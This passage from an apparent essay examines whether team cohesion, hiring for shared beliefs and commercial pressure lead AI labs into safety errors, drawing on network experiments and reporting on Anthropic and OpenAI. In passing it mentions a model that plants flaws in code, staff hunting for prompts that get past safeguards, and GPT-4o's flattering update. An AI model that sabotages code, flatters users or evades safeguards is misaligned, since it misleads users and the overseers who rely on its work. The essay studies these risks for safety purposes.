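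Splitting information between teams has a similar effect. For example, one team might know that its safeguard lets through one harmful action in ten, but accept this because another team monitors whatever gets past. The monitoring team might know that it misses half of the harmful actions that reach it, but accept this because it expects few to get past the safeguard. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, one harmful action in twenty gets past both teams, but perhaps nobody has both of the figures needed to work this out.

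Many employees also sincerely believe they should stay because, if their company fell behind, a less careful one would take its place. They could be right, but people at several labs believe this, and they can't all work at the most careful lab.

Only part of this argument concerns safety errors, because a company can understand the danger and race anyway. The two teams that each have half the figures do lead the company to believe something false. Money can also lead to false beliefs if it affects which tests a lab pays for or how much proof managers want before delaying a launch.

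Critics see the same pressures in how labs treat their safety teams. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a cycle in which executives support a safety team at first, then lose interest as commercial incentives take over, and gradually cut its funding. Some staff then speak out, and the company breaks up the team and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility. Platformer finds versions of this story at Meta and on Google's AI ethics team, so the pattern extends beyond OpenAI and beyond people who worry about extinction.

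OpenAI has broken up such teams more than once. In May 2024, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the two leaders of its superalignment team, left. The company then disbanded the team, which had worked on preventing long-term disasters from advanced AI, and spread its work across other teams. Leike said publicly that far more of the company's effort should go into safety and security. OpenAI later did the same with a seven-person team that promoted the company's stated mission, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The article discloses that its author's boyfriend works at Anthropic.

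Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, estimates that the people working on AI safety might all fit on one transatlantic flight, and compares spending on them to a rounding error beside the money spent on more powerful systems. These comparisons are only rough signs of what the companies value. Moving safety staff into the teams that build models could weaken those staff or bring them closer to the decisions, and a headcount can't show which has happened.

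### What the companies reply

Lab leaders dispute that commercial pressure decides what they release. After Leike's criticism, OpenAI's leaders wrote that they weren't yet sure when their next models would reach the company's safety bar, and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines" (Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024). Later that year, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo called the race to build human-level AI reckless. OpenAI told Fortune (2024) that it was proud of its safety record and considered rigorous debate about the risks crucial.

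Labs also point to their legal form. When former employees opposed OpenAI's plan to restructure its business, a spokesperson told Fortune that the for-profit part would be a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as the shareholders. The spokesperson also said that a nonprofit would grow with it, which set OpenAI apart from Anthropic and xAI. This structure lets directors put safety before profit, but to learn that a particular model is unsafe, they still depend on which tests their staff ran and what their staff report.

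The labs' best reply is that they need money to do good safety work, because they can't test the most advanced models without having them. Carlsmith gave a similar reason for joining Anthropic. This argument may justify a lab's existence, but it also gives worried employees a reason to accept the next release, since that release pays for their research.

### Telling money from culture

A company's culture affects how money and rank influence its decisions, which is a problem for the view that they matter more than cohesion. In April 2025, someone at OpenAI had to decide that good ratings counted for more than an expert's unease, and in October 2026 someone had to decide that three people's conduct was a breach rather than zealous work. Colleagues with different habits might have decided differently under the same investors.

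To help explain the GPT-4o update, it could be compared with any updates that did badly in A/B tests but that expert testers loved. If OpenAI usually held those back, its managers trusted the numbers whether or not they favoured a launch, and the cause was a habit of judgement. If it usually released them because of the testers' enthusiasm, its managers accepted any evidence that favoured a launch, and commercial pressure would be the better explanation. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so there may be too few such cases to be sure.

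The dismissals were policy enforcement if OpenAI also fired anyone who broke the same rules in ways that suited it, such as by showing unreleased results to an investor or giving a friendly journalist an early look at a product. If it only reprimanded those people, the policy was probably not the whole reason for the dismissals. Only someone with access to the personnel files could check how they were treated.

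Some errors brought no one any profit. A quick check could have revealed the open connection in Anthropic's hacking exercises, or that filters were not running on contractors' chats, and would hardly have delayed a launch. Commercial pressure might have left staff too busy to check, but a shared assumption explains these cases more simply. Money is a better explanation when caution would cost the lab money, such as when a tester's doubts would hold up a release.

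Labs compete for the same customers and investors but have different cultures, so comparing their errors could help separate the two causes. If close-knit labs and looser ones made the same errors, culture would matter little. The comparison is difficult because outsiders mostly learn of errors that a lab discloses or that users can't miss, as with GPT-4o. An open lab would therefore look worse than a secretive one, much as the friendlier wards did in Edmondson's study. Few outsiders have the kind of access her investigators had, though METR has had some at Anthropic and OpenAI.

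OpenAI's promise to let testers' judgement block a launch offers a cleaner test, because it changed a rule about evidence but not the company's investors or competitors. If testers' unease has since held back updates that users liked, the old way of weighing evidence was a large part of the problem. The commercial explanation becomes much more convincing if testers have kept raising doubts and those doubts have never delayed a launch.

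## Do closely connected groups solve problems worse? What experiments found

The four views differ first on whether close contact helps or harms a group. If contact ends inquiry too early, people who see all of each other's work should do worse on hard problems than people who see only some of it. If close-knit groups catch more errors, the people who see everything should do better. Researchers have tested this by giving groups of volunteers the same puzzle and controlling who could see whose answers.

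In most of these experiments, groups with less contact found better answers to hard puzzles, but one large experiment found the opposite. In nearly all the experiments, people could see each other's answers but not discuss them, which leaves out much of what colleagues do.

### Stuck on a low hill

In the bandit model, unlucky results put researchers off a good method. But a group can settle on a poor answer even when every result is accurate.

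Suppose Ruth and Petra are designing a test to catch a model that plants flaws in code. The test can include real company code, long tasks and access to software tools. These features affect each other, so some of them help only in combination:

| Features of the test | Flaws it finds |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Real code | 50% |
| Long tasks | 30% |
| Tools | 35% |
| Real code and long tasks | 45% |
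| Real code and tools | 45% |
| Long tasks and tools | 60% |
| All three | 80% |

Each week, each of them makes the single change that most improves her test, and she stops when no change would improve it. Ruth starts with real code alone, which finds 50% of the flaws. Any single change would make her test worse, so she stops. Petra starts with tools alone, which finds 35%. She adds long tasks, which raises that to 60%, and then real code, which raises it to 80%.

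If Petra sees Ruth's 50% at the start, she will probably copy Ruth's test, and neither will get past 50%. If they wait a week to compare results, Petra is already at 60%, and Ruth copies Petra's test.

Researchers picture such a problem as a landscape in which better solutions stand higher. Ruth is on top of a low hill, where every step leads down, though a higher hill exists elsewhere. Researchers call a landscape with many hills rugged. In the most common mathematical version, the NK landscape, a solution consists of N yes-or-no choices, and K sets how much the value of each choice depends on the others. When K is zero, the landscape has only one hill, and anyone can reach the top by small improvements.

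Lazer and Friedman (2007), in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*, simulated groups of problem-solvers on NK landscapes, where higher points represent better solutions. Each member copied the best solution among their neighbours if it beat their own, and otherwise tried changing one choice. On rugged landscapes, which have many hills, groups in which everyone saw everyone improved faster at first, but their members soon gathered on the same hill. In sparser groups, where each member saw only a few others, members climbed several hills before the best solution spread to everyone, and they ended with better solutions. On a landscape with a single hill, the denser groups did better because there was no wrong hill to settle on.

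### Experiments in which less contact helped

People often behave like these simulated problem-solvers. In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2005) asked volunteers to guess numbers and showed them the scores for their own and their neighbours' guesses. When there was only one best answer, groups that shared everything found it fastest. In a 2008 paper with the same title, they reported that group members tended to settle on similar guesses even when a different guess was just as good. On harder problems, according to a press release on Newswise, people did better in a "small world" network, which has tight clusters with a few links between them. Goldstone's explanation was that one cluster could pursue one answer while another pursued a different one.

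Separation can matter even more when the best solution combines discoveries from different lines of work. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) asked 144 students in groups of six to develop a remedy for a virtual virus. Players mixed three ingredients at a time, and some mixtures produced a new ingredient. Discoveries followed two separate paths, and to get beyond the third stage a player needed the third new ingredient from both. Half the groups shared all their results for 72 rounds. The rest worked in pairs for 36 rounds, then players took turns visiting another pair for a few rounds.

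None of the 12 fully connected groups found both ingredients, compared with seven of the 12 partly connected ones. The fully connected groups were ahead early on, but on average they stopped improving after 35 rounds. By then, starting on the other path would have lowered their scores for a while. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs had happened to take the same path. A lab that splits a team in two may likewise gain nothing if both halves start with the same idea.

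Another experiment used volunteers who were more like the staff of an AI lab. In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) recruited 180 data scientists for eight contests, each between two groups. The groups had ten members each, except in one contest, where they had twenty. Each group had 15 rounds to build a statistical model that accurately predicted something, such as a large company's weekly sales. Members chose which variables to include, and in the sales contest 14 variables gave 16,384 possible models. One group was fully connected, while in the other each person was linked to four neighbours. To give everyone the same amount to read, the researchers showed members of the fully connected group only its four best models.

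The fully connected groups were well ahead after the first round, in which 64% of their members copied the best model available. By the end of each of the eight contests, the sparser group had the better top model and the better average. Sparser groups found the best possible model in four contests, while fully connected groups never found it. If the network made no difference, the same type of group would win all eight only about once in 128 times. Members of both types of group spent the same share of their rounds trying new models, but those in the sparser groups worked from more varied starting points, so they discovered 36% more distinct models.

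Brackbill and Centola designed the contests to match the assumptions of Lazer and Friedman's simulation. A leader board pushed players to improve. If a new model did worse, the software returned players to their old one, so they couldn't keep a worse model for a few rounds on the way to a better one. The result applies best to workplaces that expect steady improvement, such as a lab team that has to report a higher benchmark score every week.

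### Experiments in which more contact helped

Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative Learning in Networks*, reached the opposite conclusion from 256 web-based experiments. Groups of 16 searched a map for a hidden high-scoring spot. Every player had three neighbours, but the eight networks differed in how quickly a discovery could spread to the whole group. Groups in which it spread quickly did better, even though they could have settled on one of the map's lesser peaks. Their members also explored more, contrary to what Lazer and Friedman's simulation would predict.

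Derex and Boyd think the map explains why their own result was different. Players could jump to any point on it in a single move, so a group on a low peak could still find a higher one by chance. In their remedy game, a player who wanted to change paths had to go back and work through each stage.

Contact may also help people find facts but make them less inventive in explaining what they find. In *Facts and Figuring* (2015), Shore, Bernstein and Lazer asked groups of 16 to work out the details of a fictional terrorist attack from scattered clues. People in tightly clustered networks found more varied information but proposed less varied theories. If the result carries over to safety teams, which do both kinds of work, Ines should share her strange transcript with everyone at once, but several colleagues should decide separately what it means before comparing explanations.

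### Contact with breaks

Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, varied how often people saw each other's work. Groups of three looked for the shortest route through 25 cities on a map, and each member had 17 attempts. In some groups, members saw each other's latest routes on every attempt after the first. In others, they saw them on every third attempt or never.

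Groups in constant contact found the shortest route in 33.3% of trials, compared with 48.3% for groups with breaks in contact and 44.1% for groups with no contact. The difference between the last two could be due to chance, but people who never saw each other's work had worse routes on average. Groups with breaks had average routes as good as those of groups in constant contact.

Even the person with the best route in a group learned from the others after a break in contact. The others' routes were longer, but they contained correct sections that the best route lacked. When group members were in constant contact, their three routes were usually too similar for the person with the best one to learn much.

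The advantage of breaks disappeared when the software let people reload their own best route with one click. They then tried 20% to 29% fewer different routes, and people in all three arrangements found the shortest route in about 39% of trials. A break from colleagues evidently helps little when people spend it repeating their own last answer. Similarly, a safety team that works alone for a month but reruns last month's tests may find nothing new.

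| Experiment | Task | Groups compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mason and colleagues | Guess numbers to earn a high score | Full sharing, small worlds and other networks | Full sharing was fastest on easy problems, small worlds did better on hard ones |
| Mason and Watts | Find the best spot on a map | 16 people, in eight networks with three neighbours each | Networks that spread news quickly did better |
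| Shore and colleagues | Work out an attack from clues | 16 people, in more or less clustered networks | Clustering gave more varied facts but less varied theories |
| Derex and Boyd | Develop a virtual remedy | Six people, fully connected or in pairs with visits | 0 of 12 fully connected groups and 7 of 12 partly connected ones found both key ingredients |
| Bernstein and colleagues | Find the shortest route | Three people, with constant, occasional or no contact | 33%, 48% and 44% of trials found it |
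| Brackbill and Centola | Build a predictive model | 10 or 20 people, fully connected or with four neighbours | The sparser group won all eight contests |

### Why the results differ

Some of the conflict between these results comes from how hard the problem is and how long people have to solve it. As in the bandit model, sparser groups have an advantage only on hard problems, and that advantage takes time to appear. If Brackbill and Centola had stopped their contests after one round, they would have concluded that full connection works best. So a lab that has only a few days to improve a test may be right to share everything, even if the same habit would hold it back over several months.

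How people copy each other can also reverse the result. In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) simulated groups of 100 problem-solvers who each looked at a few neighbours' solutions. In some groups they considered the best solution they saw, and in others the most common one. They adopted it only if it beat their own, and otherwise explored by themselves. On rugged landscapes, sparse networks did better than dense ones when the problem-solvers copied the best solution, but worse when they copied the most common one.

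Copying the most common solution among just three neighbours worked best. Three neighbours often have three different solutions, so there is no majority to copy and the searcher keeps exploring. When two agree, more than one person has found the solution worth keeping. Players in Mason and Watts's experiment were much more likely to copy a solution that at least two neighbours had, which may be why they benefited from better connections. Barkoczi and Galesic inferred this from the pattern of copying and don't know what rule the players had in mind.

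When Barkoczi and Galesic's problem-solvers copied the majority, they looked at a solution because it was popular, then checked whether it scored higher. This differs from the wish to conform in Weatherall and O'Connor's model, where people gain something simply by doing what their neighbours do. In a lab, a researcher of the first kind would try a colleague's popular test to see whether it worked better, while one of the second kind would use it to avoid standing out.

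More recent work suggests that how people use the information they get also matters. *Payoff selectivity drives collective intelligence during dynamic resource tracking in humans* describes an experiment in which people searched for resources that changed over time. Their success depended on how selectively they followed others who were doing well, and putting them together didn't automatically make them a more intelligent group.

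*Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) simulated groups of 16 problem-solvers, each with one of 100 skills that let them see possible steps others would miss. Members could copy a neighbour's solution or ask which steps the neighbour could see from the asker's position. A fully connected network did better than a line, in which each member knew only those beside them, when members only asked for advice, but worse when they only copied. The best solutions found by groups that only copied were also worse than those found by groups whose members worked alone.

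But in this simulation, a neighbour with the same skill can't suggest anything new, so asking neighbours helps only if their skills differ. An AI lab whose staff had all trained the same way could talk a lot and gain little from it.

### Is lasting disagreement the common factor?

Smaldino, Moser and colleagues (2024) argue in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* that many of these findings have the same cause. Groups find better solutions when something keeps different ideas in use for longer. Sparse networks, infrequent contact, varied starting beliefs, stubbornness and even mistakes in copying can all do this. In a 1991 model by James March, companies learned more about the world when their staff were slower to adopt the company's beliefs. For a lab, that would be a reason not to rush newcomers into thinking like everyone else.

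Several simulations suggest that when something else already keeps ideas varied, a dense network does better than a sparse one, so these sources of disagreement don't simply add up. This could explain why Mason and Watts's players, who kept exploring despite their contact, did well in better-connected networks. Smaldino and colleagues also accept that variety is less useful on simple problems or when members of a group want different things, and that it takes extra time.

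Such a broad principle can be made to fit any result. If a dense group succeeds, someone can always say that its members must have kept their ideas varied in some other way. Researchers can avoid this by measuring variety separately, as Brackbill and Centola did when they counted distinct models. An older experiment that Smaldino and colleagues cite is less convincing. In 1955, Guetzkow and Simon gave each member of a five-person group a card of symbols and asked the group to find the one symbol that appeared on every card. Groups with the fewest channels of communication did best, but the task mainly involved collecting information, so those groups may just have found it easier to organise themselves.

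The kind of diversity in a group also matters. Smaldino and colleagues cite a 2009 meta-analysis in which Joshi and Roh found that differences in specialism were the only kind of diversity that consistently predicted better team performance. Other differences, such as in education, gender or length of service, usually had little effect or a negative one. This fits the simulation by Akçakır and colleagues, in which advice helped because the adviser could see other possible steps. But a team's overall performance doesn't show how many errors it caught.

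### Groups discuss what everyone already knows

A group can also have all the facts it needs and fail to use them because its members mostly discuss facts they all already know. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" problems, in which the best choice becomes clear only when members combine facts that each of them knows and the others don't.

Suppose three testers are deciding whether a model is ready for release. All three know the same four facts in its favour. There are also six facts against it, and each tester knows a different two of them. Each tester therefore sees four reasons to release the model and two not to, although the group as a whole has six reasons not to. If they discuss only what all three know, they will hear nothing against release.

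Garold Stasser and William Titus began this line of research in 1985 by asking groups of students to choose among candidates for student body president. When every member had all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When the information was split up to hide that candidate's strengths, a setup called a hidden profile, fewer than a quarter did, and members mostly discussed facts that the others already had. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies with more than 3,000 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the solution than groups in which everyone had all the facts. Groups that discussed more of the facts known to only one member made better decisions.

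These experiments suggest that talking a lot isn't enough to reveal errors. They don't show that cohesion causes the problem, because groups without close ties have it too. Ines could be in constant contact with her team and still never mention the transcript, because they keep discussing the 2,000 clean trials that everyone has seen. Someone would have to ask each team member what they know that the others don't. Seeing less of her colleagues' work wouldn't make Ines more likely to mention the transcript.

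### Scientists and teams at work

Among working scientists, repeated contact may make published claims less reliable. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, used results from a large programme of automated experiments to check published claims that a drug or other chemical changes a gene's activity. Among about 2,500 claims with more than one published finding, those from centralised communities, where the same authors contribute to many of the papers and methods are similar, were less likely to hold up. Claims held up more often when more independent teams had studied them with more varied methods.

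This study is closer to a lab's situation than a number-guessing game is, because nobody could tell the scientists the right answer at the time. Five papers by overlapping teams may look like five confirmations but all repeat the same mistake. However, the scientists chose their own colleagues and topics, so centralised communities may have studied effects that were harder to reproduce in the automated experiments. Members of these communities also used similar methods, so the study can't show whether the harm came from that similarity or from their contact with each other.

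Research on ordinary teams is more favourable to close ties. *Patterns of ties in problem-solving networks and their dynamic properties* cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies, covering teams of three to 15 people, in which teams with denser ties performed modestly better. Other studies found that a moderate number of ties was best, or found no link. Brackbill and Centola point out that such studies can't establish whether the network caused the performance, and members of a successful team may enjoy talking to each other more. Much of a team's work also consists of coordinating and finishing things, and dense ties help with that, whatever their effect on the search for new ideas.

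### From puzzles to safety judgements

These experiments apply most directly to safety work in which people can score each attempt. Suppose a lab asks ten staff to look for prompts that get past a model's safeguards. They can see at once whether a prompt works, and only one of them needs to find a serious weakness, so the best result matters more than the average. For this kind of search, the experiments support working separately and comparing results occasionally. If all ten copy the first prompt that partly works, they may spend their time improving it and miss a much worse weakness elsewhere.

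Judging whether a model is safe is harder, because there is no score to check against. The data scientists could see how accurate each model was, and every route between the cities had a measurable length. Ines's team can't see what share of real misbehaviour its test detects. Smaldino and colleagues note that the simulations they reviewed assume a well-defined problem, where everyone can agree which solution is better. Two safety researchers may disagree about whether a test on made-up companies reveals anything about real work, and they have no score that would settle it.

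*Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports experiments on a version of the Delphi method, in which people answer a question, see others' anonymous answers and may then revise their own. People influenced each other even on purely logical questions. How accurate a group became depended strongly on whether the question was "tricky", meaning that people were likely to answer it confidently but wrongly. Most of the learning came from people who admitted they were undecided. A safety question can be tricky in this sense, since 2,000 clean trials look like a convincing answer. On such a question, showing everyone a confident majority's answer could do harm, and a lab that expects its staff always to have an opinion may lose the people most able to learn.

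The experiments also leave out most of what defenders of a close-knit culture value. Volunteers who can only look at each other's routes or recipes can't ask what an odd result means or admit a mistake, and they have no friendship to risk by disagreeing. The absence of loyalty makes the experiments a cleaner test of contact, but it also removes any benefit that comes from trust. Akçakır and colleagues suggest that advice could make a dense network better than a sparse one, but they showed this with simulated problem-solvers. A fairer test for AI labs would give teams of colleagues and teams of strangers the same model with a hidden fault, let them talk freely, and let them decide when to stop testing.

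## How alike and how closely connected people in AI labs are

Most of these experiments used strangers who solved a puzzle and then left. An AI lab selects its staff partly for their beliefs and keeps them together for years. Staff at Anthropic seem unusually alike in what they expect from AI. It is much less certain how densely they communicate or whether loyalty stops them from disagreeing.

### Hiring for a mission

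Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough, though some former staff also mention personal conflicts. Most early recruits came from the AI safety community. Many also came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good and came to see AI as one of the most neglected dangers.

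Every candidate at Anthropic has a culture interview with an employee. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, describes an applicant who had to say how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Interviewers also ask about a moral dilemma the candidate has faced. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a Washington Post investigation reporting that even applicants for back-office jobs had such an interview. One hiring manager told a candidate it was a bit of an "are you ready for the cult" interview.

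These questions select for values more than for ways of thinking. Two people who would give up a fortune for safety can still disagree about whether a test works. Someone who doesn't mind losing money may find it easier to ask for a delay. The interview may also select for preparation, since some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching. A source told Mills that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has questioned whether newer staff are joining for the right reasons.

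People also sort themselves between labs. Suppose two labs each employ 50 researchers who worry about catastrophe and 50 who don't. Then 30 worried researchers from one lab swap places with 30 unworried ones from the other. The industry still has the same mix of opinions, but within each lab the chance that two randomly chosen colleagues differ has fallen from about a half to about a third.

Something like this may have happened between OpenAI and Anthropic. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in its 2025 report on tech talent that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as the reverse. The ratio between Google DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly eleven to one. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, thought people at OpenAI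 had not taken the stakes to heart, while those at Anthropic understood the risks well but felt locked in a race.

SignalFire also estimated that Anthropic kept 80% of its staff for two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. These estimates come from an investor and predate much of Anthropic's growth. They are also a poor measure of loyalty, because people may stay for shares they haven't yet earned or because they can't easily go elsewhere. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had used agreements to bar some British staff from joining a competitor for up to a year.

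Less is public about how the other two labs choose people for their beliefs. Google DeepMind at least began as two groups, the London company DeepMind and Google's own research group, Google Brain, which Google merged in 2023.

### What Anthropic's staff expect

In August 2026 Anthropic asked its own staff and American adults many of the same questions about AI's future. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. Over half of the staff also expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, while 5% of American workers expected the same of their own jobs.

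If everyone who didn't answer yes to the Nobel question answered no, two randomly chosen members of staff would agree about it 84% of the time, and two adults from the general sample 52% of the time. A Korean summary of the research, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults. Anthropic was growing so fast that 1,334 people could have been between a quarter and half of the company, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

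This is the best evidence from any lab that staff are alike, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. They work with advanced models every day and may know more than the public. Staff and the public also reasoned in much the same way. In both groups, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong.

The survey can't show whether Anthropic's staff are more alike than OpenAI's, because nobody has asked both groups the same questions. It also can't show whether Anthropic hired people who already held these views or whether they persuaded each other after they arrived. A lab could find out by surveying recruits in their first week and again a year later. If their answers barely change, hiring explains the agreement, and having staff see less of each other's work wouldn't reduce it much.

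A shared expectation of fast progress could affect safety judgements in either direction. People who hold it will probably be quick to suspect that a new model can do research by itself, and if they are wrong, they err on the side of caution. But they may also be too ready to believe that AI will solve the problem of controlling AI. Nolan reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI hope more powerful models will work out how to build safer ones.

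### Talking constantly in a company of thousands

Amodei says he spends a third or more of his time on Anthropic's culture. *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes Amodei's company-wide talks, which staff call "Dario Vision Quests". Every two weeks he speaks for an hour about anything from products to geopolitics, and a large share of the staff attend. He also answers questions in his own Slack channel. He says he can be "entirely unfiltered" with staff because Anthropic tries to hire people it trusts.

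According to *Mission as Management*, a management writer's post about the company, many other staff also write openly in their own "notebook", a Slack channel for their passing thoughts, hopes and fears.

The talks could spread a safety error, while the notebooks could help people catch it. A talk that everyone hears resembles the royal family in Bala and Goyal's model, whose bad luck can mislead the whole population at once. Ines could post her strange transcript in a notebook without having to decide whether it deserved a meeting. If her colleagues read the notebook, one who had seen something similar might find it.

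As a lab grows, each person can follow a smaller share of their colleagues' work. When Ivan Vendrov joined Anthropic in late 2022, about forty people worked in its office. The company had 2,500 employees by February 2026 and more than 5,000 by November. Forty people form 780 pairs, while 5,000 form about 12.5 million. Someone who can follow the work of fifty colleagues could have kept up with everyone in that first office, but only 1% of the company today. More than half of the November staff had joined since February, even if nobody left in between.

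Anthropic as a whole can't be close to a complete network. Vendrov's memoir, published in October 2026, describes it as a massive organisation "with many silos and secrets". Amodei also has a history of restricting information. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a profile in The Information, recounts that he made much of his team's code and many of its Slack channels private at OpenAI, which was then still encouraging staff to share research openly. He wanted to keep dangerous findings from spreading, a reasonable aim for a lab.

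These accounts suggest a company of tightly connected teams, with secrecy between some of them and a chief executive whom everyone hears. This is only a guess, because Anthropic hasn't published data on who sees whose results. If it's right, the company could suffer from too much contact within teams and too little between some of them. Ines's team might settle on an answer within a day, while another team has evidence against it that Ines isn't allowed to see.

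OpenAI seems to have grown in a similar way. Calvin French-Owen, the engineer who left in 2025, wrote that it went from a little over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 during his year there, and that nearly all communication happened on Slack. He estimated that people had built three or four prototypes of its coding agent, Codex, before the company decided to launch one. The duplicated work took extra time but kept several ideas under consideration. French-Owen worked on a product, so his account doesn't show whether safety teams had the same freedom to try rival approaches.

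### Doubts that people keep to themselves

The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people who knew Anthropic's culture, including several current and former employees. In the passages Slashdot quotes, the newspaper says staff treat it as obvious that AI will inevitably surpass humans, that the United States must limit China's AI development, and that Claude might be conscious. One former employee summed up the attitude as a belief that gaining power is responsible if Anthropic does it responsibly.

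The former employee, like others in the article, spoke anonymously to avoid retaliation from the company. If many staff share that fear, disagreement is risky, though people also ask for anonymity because they have signed confidentiality agreements. Since reporters choose whom to call, a dozen interviews can show that an attitude exists but not how common it is. In *The Cult of Anthropic*, Palazzolo calls Anthropic's staff perhaps the most ideologically devoted of any model developer's, which is also a judgment based on impressions.

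In his signed memoir *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) describes how he came to keep quiet about his doubts while he held a junior job at the company from October 2022 to May 2023. Within weeks he doubted the company's alignment research, because he couldn't see how training helpful and honest assistants would work for much more capable models. But his colleagues were brilliant, the company was testing its ideas by experiment, and the leaders were "very responsive to criticism", so he decided he should be more open-minded and, in his words, swallowed his doubts. In December he still felt that the company wasn't doing what mattered, but he couldn't win any of the arguments.

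Vendrov kept quiet because he respected the people he disagreed with and took their better arguments as a reason to distrust his own judgement, not because he was afraid or had a bullying leader. This may often be wise, but in an office full of skilled debaters, a junior employee with a correct but vague suspicion will also lose the argument. The testers who thought that GPT-4o "felt" slightly off had a similar problem at OpenAI. Even when a leader welcomes criticism, people who don't think they have a case won't speak up.

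Vendrov also recalls a lunch at which someone said they were all there because they were worried about extinction. A teammate replied that some people just thought the technology was cool. After an awkward pause, the conversation moved on. No one punished the teammate, but newcomers could learn from such a moment which motives were respectable.

His memoir warrants some caution because he took few notes at the time, reconstructed the conversations from memory and chose emotionally intense moments. His doubts were about the company's strategy, so they don't show that staff overlooked a fault in a particular model. The company he describes was also about a hundredth of its present size.

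Shaya Zarkesh worked at Anthropic from October 2024 until about August 2026 and came to lead a team that built tools for its researchers. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) argues that staff have a motive to think badly of other labs. Part of Anthropic's case for building powerful AI is that it doesn't trust anyone else to lead, and that case weakens if its competitors look better. People who see themselves as altruists also find it painful to consider that their work may do harm. Zarkesh was already questioning the company's effect on the world before leaving, but only afterwards recognised the extent of this motivated reasoning (arguing towards a conclusion one wants to be true).

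Coxon separately described what felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. The profile in The Information mentions a joke inside Anthropic that Amodei has a derangement syndrome about OpenAI's Sam Altman. Distrust of competitors is therefore one of the better-supported shared attitudes at the company. This distrust concerns other people's conduct and may be justified, so it isn't a safety error in itself. But it could contribute to one if fear of being beaten by a competitor led staff to accept weak evidence about their own model.

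New influences may also explain why Zarkesh's views changed. In the three months after leaving, Zarkesh had hundreds of conversations with employees of other labs, AI safety researchers and journalists. If people absorb the views around them, as Carlsmith feared he would at Anthropic, Zarkesh may have absorbed theirs. The letter shows that the old assumptions were easier to see from outside, but it doesn't show that the new view is free of assumptions.

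Zarkesh also points out that few people leave Anthropic, so few ever make this comparison. If Anthropic continued to keep 80% of its staff over each two-year period, about 70% would remain after forty months, the time in which the Navy's carriers replaced almost their whole crews. Anthropic has many newcomers, but probably few veterans who have worked elsewhere and come back.

### Speaking out while still employed

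Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after only four months and wrote that the labs were "gambling with our lives". Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*, an interview with him two days later, that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, although he still held equity in OpenAI. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead, but he expected that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners.

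Coxon's resignation shows that at least one person put his conscience before his shares and his colleagues' approval. But four months is little time to form loyalties, and he did not feel able to speak until he had resigned, so his case is weak evidence of an open culture. The response from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is more informative. He wrote publicly that Coxon was right, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

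Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, also agreed publicly, speaking only for himself. He wrote that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems and that more senior employees are more worried. In July, according to Nolan, more than 1,300 employees of several labs had signed a letter calling for tools to slow the automation of AI development.

All this is hard to reconcile with the idea that staff are afraid to mention danger. Hubinger still led his team afterwards, and Newton (2026) notes in *The AI safety vibe shift* that Hubinger had been giving similar warnings since at least 2022. Newton discloses in the column that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

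However, Hubinger was agreeing with his employer about the size of the danger. In a 2022 memo to staff, Amodei had put the chance that human-level AI would destroy or permanently stunt humanity at 20% to 30%. That covers more outcomes than Hubinger's figure, but an employee who says 10% is hardly contradicting him. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan took more independence, since it reflects poorly on the company's own work. Stronger evidence of independence would be an employee writing that a particular test in the latest risk report was worthless, or that the leaders were exaggerating the danger.

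Vendrov's view that leaders responded well to criticism also seems to conflict with the profile in The Information, which says Amodei rarely takes advice from outside his inner circle. Both could be accurate. The complaints in the profile come largely from investors and concern matters such as the company's dispute with the Pentagon, while Vendrov was describing how leaders treated their own staff when the company was small. Neither source shows how today's leaders react when a junior researcher doubts a safety test.

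### The field that labs recruit from

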